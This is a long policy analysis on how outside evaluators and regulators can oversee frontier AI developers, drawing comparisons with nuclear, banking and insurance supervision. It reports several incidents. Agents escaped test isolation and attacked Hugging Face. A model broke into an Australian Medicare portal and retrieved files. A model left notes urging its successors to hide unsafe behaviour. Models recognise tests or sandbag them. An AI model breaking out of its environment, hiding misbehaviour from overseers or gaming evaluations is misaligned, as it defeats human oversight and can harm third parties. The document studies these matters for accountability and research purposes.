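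| CAISSI | None to compel access or delay release | Voluntary; detailed terms undisclosed | Undisclosed | Less than a third of UK AISI's staff; $10 million a year, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | Halted in June 2026 |
| NSA, under Executive Order 14409 | Decides which models are "covered"; participation is voluntary | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Benchmarks and threshold classified |
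| European Commission | Can demand information and access, fine companies and order a recall | By legal demand, including source code | Training documents by legal demand; little reach over models used only in-house | More than 125 AI Office staff in 2025, not all on these models | Use of its powers largely undisclosed |
| California | Reporting duties, with penalties up to $1 million per violation | None under the act | Companies' summaries of risks from internal use | Dedicated staff and budget undisclosed | Anonymised yearly summary of incidents from 2027 |
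| New York, from January 2027 | Reporting duties, with penalties up to $3 million | None under the act | What companies report | New office; staff undisclosed | Companies publish their frameworks |

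## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

The British and American government institutes mostly test an AI model shortly before its release. By then, the company has spent months training the model, and its staff may already be using it. The tests therefore reveal little about what happened during training or how closely the company supervises unreleased models.

Some of the worst accidents could happen in that earlier period, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its example is a model that, while only employees have access to it, tampers with the training of its successor. Apollo also says that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs. A model may also recognise a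 test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An outsider who tests only the finished model might never learn of this.

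METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, evaluated the same model in June 2026. OpenAI let METR query the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without safeguards, and read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also answered questions about risk, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post. METR had earlier tried to assess whole companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which several developers described how they used and monitored AI internally. Those companies also decided which private information METR could disclose.

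### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could carry out computer attacks. The agents in the test were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, describes a weekend-long attack with more than 17,000 actions. METR reported on 26 August that there were about 1,200 agents and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised.

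Press accounts described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test. METR thought the attack was meant mainly to find out how the scoring worked, and less to steal the answers.

Testing before release would have come too late, because the attack happened during OpenAI's own development work. An outside tester might later have measured the same hacking ability in the finished model, but a test of the model doesn't cover the barriers around the agents or the staff's supervision of them, which were also part of the failure.

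OpenAI afterwards invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a critical article in Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI. Three people would each have to read about eight messages a minute to get through 70,000 in six eight-hour days. The investigators instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

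Nuclear regulators have long depended on tools in a similar way. They have to trust computer codes for calculations they can't do by hand, but they can at least check the codes against experiments. Tools for reading the records of AI agents have had much less testing, and Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the tools themselves require evaluation. The investigators' account is still better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, since they saw original records and stated the limits of their work. But an investigation that begins after an attack can only help prevent later attacks.

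### From promises to contracts

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators who would work inside the company. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access that day.

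Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia made a weaker promise by signing the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on its safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company could plausibly satisfy this pledge with a much narrower arrangement than the one Amodei and Altman had described.

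The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

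Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would control their methods and conclusions, while it would keep the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek the right to approve whole reports.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. This gap closely resembles the information asymmetry that older regulators face.

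Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

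Excluding architecture could matter for safety because much current monitoring relies on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. If a company changed its design so that more of the reasoning happened in internal numbers, this monitoring would catch less, and an evaluator who couldn't ask about the design might have trouble working out why. Anthropic has a legitimate reason to keep its architecture secret, but people familiar with the negotiations had warned that this kind of information would cause disputes.

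METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted content. This extends what METR (2026) did in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, when it read the unredacted text and gave its opinion of the redactions.

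METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of a company risk report. "Independent evaluators" of Anthropic can therefore differ in how much they see and whether they need its approval to publish.

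A METR assessment published on 5 November gives some idea of what a reader of private documents can add. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In a private version, it gave a central estimate slightly under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

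Anthropic's public sentence was true, so a rule against false statements would not have prohibited it. METR could correct the impression the sentence gave only because METR had seen the underlying figures. Brinsa objects that readers still could not see most of the evidence and had to trust METR. That is a real loss for readers, though a smaller one than having to trust Anthropic.

### OpenAI's four assessors

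OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It presented them as a first phase, focused on models in training and internal use. Each organisation has a different task and different access.

Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study "subversion", meaning a model's covert attempts to weaken the controls on itself or its successors. They will test four claims, based on ones Apollo had proposed in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026):

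- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

For the first claim, Apollo can look at training data and records of the model's attempts, written reasoning and rewards. Apollo can also question checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intermediate stages of training. If a habit appears in one checkpoint but not in the one before, the training between them is the obvious place to look for the cause. The third claim is harder to establish, because monitoring records can't show an attempt that the monitoring missed.

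METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR can choose its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment was less extensive than METR's proposal for such assessments. The two have also agreed in principle on a test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

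Transluce, another nonprofit, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although it will also publish findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

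Apollo published its terms in some detail, so its agreement is the easiest to compare with Anthropic's.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Duration | "Ongoing", in Amodei's September promise | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records |
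| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property |
| Contact with staff | Open, outside the excluded categories | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because it is unfavourable |
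| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI differ most in access to information that nobody thought to mention in the contract. METR can normally see this information, whereas Apollo has to ask for it. This puts Apollo at a disadvantage, because outsiders often don't know what to ask for. One advantage of Apollo's narrower task is that readers will know exactly which claims Apollo tested and can see if any remain unresolved.

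OpenAI's terms also restrict how Apollo can use what it hears in conversations. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal "attestation". If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstanding, but it also means Apollo relies on OpenAI to confirm some of the evidence against OpenAI.

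An employee whom OpenAI has not approved may still approach the assessors, but Apollo must then involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This requirement would probably discourage a worried employee more than any redaction rule. Japan's authorities made a serious mistake when they gave TEPCO the name of the inspector who had reported it, and under Apollo's arrangement OpenAI would routinely learn of the contact.

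### Altman's promise and the critics

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that evaluators who can speak only to approved colleagues are not much like employees.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

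Both sides' accounts of the access can be accurate without settling whether Altman kept his promise. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that it does not provide employee-level access, and he is right on an ordinary reading of the words. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, and they probably satisfy its looser pledge.

Anthropic's critics focus more on the size of the team. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and that some things would go unreviewed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. A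 small team can be useful, as the NRC has only two resident inspectors at a plant, but those two have the support of regional specialists and decades of written procedures, while METR has to develop its methods as it works.

The evaluators' independence is also disputed. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

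METR's record is the best evidence that evaluators can work inside a company and still criticise it. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the size and framing of a staff survey the company had relied on. An organisation eager to please Anthropic would probably not have published that. But social ties may still influence which questions evaluators think to ask, and a few critical reports can't rule this out.

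Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic named it as an embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work, and the two companies also run a joint business group. In an open letter reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's criteria call for evaluators who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one customer, but the managers who run the joint business may depend on Anthropic.

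Even an evaluator that takes no money needs the company's permission to continue. METR could lose its access, which is much of the reason people listen to it, just as a strict auditor in Gujarat could lose customers.

It would be hard to replace these specialists with complete outsiders. Apollo acknowledges in *All Science Papers* that developers have more context and expertise for investigating their own training than outsiders can feasibly build up, but argues that outside evaluators can partly make up for this by studying several companies and specialising in deception. A ban on working at two companies at once would protect trade secrets but make it harder to gain experience across companies.

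### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited banking as a precedent for his September promise, and Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, work full time inside the largest ones. They see the banks' day-to-day operations and can follow a problem for months.

The government appoints bank examiners, and a bank cannot replace one who asks difficult questions. Anthropic, by contrast, chose METR. OpenAI chose its four assessors and can also approve individual members of some of their teams, according to Mother Jones.

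Banks pay for their own supervision through fees that depend largely on their size. These fees put much less pressure on the supervisor than a contract puts on an auditor, because the OCC sets them and a bank owes them whatever the findings. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Its financial independence is arguably greater than that of bank supervisors, while Accenture's contract gives it less.

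METR differs most from bank examiners in its legal power. American law lets bank examiners inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Banks can give examiners privileged legal documents without losing the privilege against other parties, whereas Anthropic's agreement excludes such documents. If examiners find a dangerous practice, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its managers. METR can ask questions and publish what it learns, but it cannot make Anthropic answer or delay a training run.

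Through a lawsuit, courts can force an AI company to produce internal documents and make its employees testify. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But lawsuits are slow and usually start after something has gone wrong.

Embedded evaluators can publish their findings, a clear advantage over bank examiners. Bank examination reports are confidential by law, partly because a bad one could start a run on the bank. The public learns about most supervisory failures only after a bank gets into trouble.

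Resident examiners with full legal powers can also miss a lot. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made by its London office, although the OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank. In 2013 a Senate subcommittee found that the bank had left the trading portfolio out of routine reports to the agency, and that examiners had not followed up repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits. More staff and authority would help METR, but companies could still withhold information, and evaluators could still fail to act on what they had.

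### Insurers in place of auditors

Some people would rather rely on insurers than on auditors chosen by the developers. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that developers of advanced AI should be liable for the harm their systems cause, even without proof of negligence, and that the law should make them carry insurance. Because an insurer would then have its own money at risk, it could inspect a company before offering a policy, charge more if the safeguards were poor, or refuse to cover a particular training run.

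Outside inspection has worked for some dangerous machines. From the 1860s, the Hartford Steam Boiler company insured boilers against explosions and had its own engineers inspect them regularly. It insured thousands of similar boilers, and enough of them failed for the engineers to learn which defects were dangerous.

AI insurers have no comparable record of losses, and a company's models change every few months. Some American insurers responded in 2025 by asking state regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. An insurer also starts out knowing as little as a regulator does. It can cancel a policy if the customer lied on the application, but only after discovering the lie.

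The largest accidents are a harder problem, because every policy has a limit. Suppose an AI accident would cause $100 billion of damage and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected damage is $100 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion expects to lose only $1 million a year, so it has little reason to spend more than that amount on prevention. The developer's own incentive to prevent the accident is also limited, because it cannot pay more than it owns.

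Weil recognised this problem and proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Under this rule, OpenAI might have had to pay far more than the direct damage from the Hugging Face attack. But a judge or jury would have to estimate how likely the worse outcome had been, and would probably depend on the company's records and experts to do it.

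Developers would presumably still choose their insurers, so an insurer with strict inspectors could lose business to a more lenient one. Insurers also have no general duty to publish what they find. Nuclear insurers send inspectors to American plants, but Congress still requires the owners to have a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Owners must also buy about $500 million of private cover for each site, and a shared industry fund raises the total available to about $16 billion. Compensation for the Fukushima accident has exceeded 10 trillion yen, several times as much.

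## Does the same asymmetry hold for frontier AI?

People who compare AI developers with the owners of nuclear plants usually rely on an argument like this one:

1. The developer knows things that bear on safety and the evaluator does not.
2. The evaluator cannot establish those things independently.
3. The developer gains from a favourable account of its product.
4. Outside checks cover only a small sample of the product and of the work behind it.

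Serious faults will therefore pass unseen.

The Hamaoka case fits every premise. Chubu knew how it had chosen its seismic waves, the regulator never drew its own sample, Chubu could expect an earlier restart with a lower figure, and officials saw only the 20 waves Chubu showed them. But an informant eventually exposed the manipulation, so even when every premise holds, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that serious faults can go undetected for years. Whether that conclusion applies to AI depends on how well each premise describes AI developers and their evaluators.

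### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release. One task was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics. When these proved hard to find, the model broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of that statement, says the model ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

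In November a minister released almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages about the breach. Most of the dates below come from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age's summary of these documents.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after searching past training and test runs |
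| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

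Apparently nobody knew about the breach for almost eight weeks. OpenAI had the records but had not searched them, so it could have found the problem by looking, as the owner of Davis-Besse could have found the cavity in its reactor's lid. OpenAI then knew about the breach for 29 days before the Australian government did. This information asymmetry mattered because anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it. Services Australia took the portal offline the day it confirmed the problem, so it would probably have done so a month earlier if OpenAI had written in August.

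OpenAI said in its September statement that the delay occurred because it wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had learned to report such incidents even with partial information. He said the company had chosen a general inbox because staff saw the breach as a technical matter for technical people, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

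Most importantly, he agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The evidence was on the government's own server the whole time, so better monitoring of that server could have revealed the breach without OpenAI's help. A nuclear regulator rarely has that opportunity, because the evidence is usually inside the licensee's plant.

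The government also relied on OpenAI to learn what the model had done. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys, and an official briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September contained a similar assurance. Ministers had this description for ten days before OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more in the meantime or used the word "credentials" differently.

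OpenAI also decided which events were worth reporting. It described activity at four Australian public bodies, but according to Smalley and Greig, it said the episode at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its criterion for disclosure, because it "seemed consistent with public access". That criterion may be sensible, but a plant manager made a similar decision about the counterfeit pump shaft, and the NRC never received the report.

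### What developers do not know about their own models

The Medicare case supports the claim that developers know things evaluators don't. It is also evidence that developers themselves don't know about some risks. OpenAI evidently did not expect a question about skin medicines to end in a break-in, so nobody could have disclosed that risk in May.

Developers are often in this position because they choose the training data, the size of the model and how to reward good answers, but an automatic process then adjusts the billions of weights. Reactor engineers, by contrast, choose each pipe and valve for a reason. Researchers can read every weight in a model but cannot tell what most of them do. Anthropic's Dario Amodei acknowledged in 2025 that developers do not understand how their own models work.

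In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and within days users noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update. It later said that its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. An outside evaluator with all of OpenAI's test results would have seen the same good results. The only useful private knowledge was the testers' unease. Like the doubts of Edison's engineers about the steam velocities at San Onofre, it was real but too vague for anyone to think of reporting it.

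Outsiders sometimes discover a problem first, even when the developer has better tools to study it. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, most of whom did not work for a large developer, gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave hostile or dangerous answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Other researchers, whom the team had surveyed beforehand, did not predict this. OpenAI's staff later found patterns inside the model that helped explain the effect, and showed that a little further training could reverse it.

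In cases like these, developers and regulators share much of the ignorance. This makes the nuclear analogy less apt but also more worrying, because a duty to disclose can't supply knowledge that nobody has. The better parallel is the 1972 hearings on emergency cooling, when neither the vendors nor the Atomic Energy Commission knew whether the water would reach the core in time. Regulators responded with pessimistic assumptions and a programme of experiments. AI evaluators can copy the experiments fairly easily, but the assumptions are harder to copy because nobody knows which ones would be pessimistic enough.

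Developers still know much that outsiders don't, including what went into the training data, which problems appeared during training, how staff use unreleased models and which safeguards have failed. But they know far less about why a model behaves as it does or what it will do in a new situation.

### An evaluator can run the model

The best reason to reject the analogy is that an AI evaluator can test the actual product in the situation that matters. A nuclear regulator can't break a working reactor's main pipe to see whether the fuel survives. An evaluator can ask a model for help with a weapon, or let it act on its own in a simulated company network, thousands of times without hurting anyone. Every copy of a model also has the same weights, so a result for one copy applies to the others if they run with the same instructions, tools and safeguards. A valve test at one plant is much weaker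 evidence about a valve at another.

The world's reactors would need to run for more than 7,000 years without an accident to confirm an accident rate below one in a million reactor-years. For a model that misbehaves at random in response to some kind of request, three million trials without a failure would be equally good evidence of a failure rate below one in a million. At one cent per trial, this would cost $30,000.

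Tests of this kind have produced findings that did not depend on the developer's account, such as the flaws that American testers found in ChatGPT Agent. The testers could watch the attack succeed, so they did not have to recalculate anything from OpenAI's figures. In this respect, they are better placed than the NRC.

The arithmetic holds only if the trials are a fair sample of the model's behaviour in use. Evaluators have reason to doubt this because models may recognise tests, evaluators may not have enough time to draw out everything a model can do, and much of what matters happens in settings that tests do not cover.

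#### Recognising the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, whereas an AI model can develop evaluation awareness without anyone intending it, because its training data include descriptions of AI tests and many tests look artificial.

Suppose a model misbehaves in one real case out of 100, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will then see misbehaviour in one trial out of 1,000. Running three million more trials would reduce the random error in that figure but not the bias, so the measured rate would still be a tenth of the true rate.

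In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed leading models a mixture of records from tests and from ordinary use and asked which were which. The best models did much better than chance, though not quite as well as people. That September, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that covert rule-breaking fell sharply in models they had trained to avoid it. But the models also recognised tests more often, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

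Also in 2025, Anthropic tried to get around the problem by suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often. In early 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it referred so often to being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without much more work.

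These measurements probably understate the problem, since they mostly count cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion or answered a direct question. A model that recognised a test without writing about it would be harder to notice. But the measurements don't show that models are deceiving anyone, since a model may behave better in a test for the same reason a person answers more carefully in an exam.

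Evaluation awareness weakens some results much more than others. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is more ambiguous, because the model may have held back. In an exercise that the UK AI Security Institute published in late 2025, one team trained some models to underperform deliberately, and another team could not reliably identify them. Reassuring results about a model's behaviour are the weakest, because a model that recognises the test can behave well for it.

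The available remedies make evaluators partly dependent on the developer again. Evaluators can build more realistic tests from records of real use, which the developer holds. They can suppress a model's internal signs that it recognizes a test only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals. They can ask whether the developer trained the model on material from earlier tests, but they have to trust the answer or inspect the training data.

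#### Time to draw out what a model can do

In AI evaluation, elicitation means getting a model's best performance by trying different instructions, giving it tools, and allowing it several attempts and more computing time. An evaluator who does this badly will underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve with the model.

The Zero Energy results show how much the time limit can matter. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours, so the UK AI Security Institute would have counted at least six of them as failures if it had stopped every run after a day. In other simulated attacks, the institute has also found that models get further with more compute, with no obvious limit in the range it tested.

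An attacker can keep trying for as long as the model is available and share successful methods with others, while evaluators may have only days or weeks to test it. Their estimate of a dangerous ability is therefore usually a minimum, whereas a reactor owner who follows Appendix K calculates something closer to a maximum. Evaluators could add a safety margin to allow for later improvements in technique, but they have little evidence on how large it should be.

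#### Training and internal use

No test before release would have caught the Medicare breach, because OpenAI never meant to release the model. Even an evaluator with early access might have missed it, because the model could not have reached the portal from an isolated test environment, and the weakness that let it in was in an Australian server. The breach came from a combination of the model, an open internet connection, an ordinary research question and monitoring that failed to raise an alarm.

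Evaluators can investigate such combinations only if they can see how the company works. OpenAI says it has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff. An evaluator who only queries a finished model over a network connection can't check these claims about internal controls, just as an inspector can't confirm that a licensee's technicians test a valve every month without visiting the site or examining the records.

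### Who gains from a favourable account

AI developers have at least as much to gain from good results as Boeing or Chubu did. A favourable assessment lets a company release a model sooner in a market where rivals replace their best models every few months. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, examined these pressures. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that can discourage staff from raising concerns. Developers assured the MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its models meet it.

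A developer can also make its models look good without lying, by improving whatever the public tests measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of customers. The companies gradually learn which abilities the tests reward and invest in those, even when customers need something else. Keeping the test questions secret narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. The simulation is meant to suggest hypotheses, not to forecast. Its regulator cannot observe a model's abilities and has to rely on scores, incident reports and news. That describes many governments fairly well, but it is too pessimistic for a body like the UK AI Security Institute, which runs its own tests.

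Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach even though, by its own account, the Australians might never have found it. A company that cared only about appearances could have kept quiet, although after the Hugging Face incident it may have expected to be found out eventually. Developers also benefit when outsiders find a weakness before criminals do, so testing for security flaws serves both sides. A reactor owner has less reason to welcome an inspector who finds that a pump needs replacing, because the repair costs money and does not prevent an attack.

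Their interests diverge more over findings that would delay a release or show that staff had lost control of a model. After Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on its systems, OpenAI took five days to confirm that its agents were responsible, according to Smalley and Greig. The company discussed its agents' misuse of a German wiki only after Reuters reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

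Governments have their own reasons to prefer that little is made public. The released documents show that the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without "mutual agreement". Australian ministers later published the recommendations of their review but not its findings. Australian security agencies have also argued for letting American companies train models in the country, because this would give the government access to leading systems and influence over them. A government that wants an industry's investment or its cooperation on security may hesitate to embarrass it, and the Atomic Energy Commission had a stronger form of this conflict.

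### Duties to tell the truth and to speak up

A licensee that recognises a significant safety problem has two working days to tell the NRC. In Australia, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the inquiry that they could choose whether to tell the government about a breach by their agents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a law.

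Other jurisdictions have gone further, but unevenly. Fortune (2026) reports that the European deadlines are 15 days for a serious incident and two days for the most severe. It also reports that the European Commission had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki, but would not say when. According to Fortune, no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. California does require reports of critical safety incidents, but it defines these mainly by death, injury or a serious increase in catastrophic risk, so the requirement would probably not have covered a break-in at a statistics portal.

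Australia now plans a mandatory reporting system. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, and intends to introduce a bill in 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the review asks the government to consider compulsory reports with deadlines, and to find ways to encourage reports of near misses. It also suggests considering a criminal offence for a company whose model does harm after the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

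These proposals conflict. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records. If companies can be prosecuted for anything such a search finds, they have a reason to search less. Australia's parliamentary committee therefore recommends barring regulators from using the contents of compulsory reports to impose penalties, though they could still investigate independently, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). American aviation offers similar protection. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

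The protection would work best alongside a duty to keep and search records, because a company could otherwise avoid both the report and the penalty by not looking. The proposed offence might help, since a company that never monitored its agents would find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable steps.

Voluntary practice can also improve under pressure. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had informed the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. But the company did so in the week before he appeared at the inquiry, when it had unusually strong reasons to be prompt.

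### Sample, speed and science

AI evaluators examine a much larger share of the product than nuclear inspectors do, since they can give a model more tasks in a week than an inspector could observe in a career. But they see almost none of the training and test runs, and the Medicare breach was one event among what OpenAI described as billions of them.

OpenAI's search of those records suggests how much full coverage would cost. According to Information Age, OpenAI was using about 7,000 specialised processors to review some 50 petabytes of data, at more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, the American testing centre's basic annual budget of $10 million would last less than three weeks. The search goes back only to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Anthropic said it had reviewed hundreds of millions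 of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. As far as is publicly known, no outsider has repeated either search. Realistically, an evaluator would have to repeat a small part of the work and check how the company did the rest, as the NRC does with calculations.

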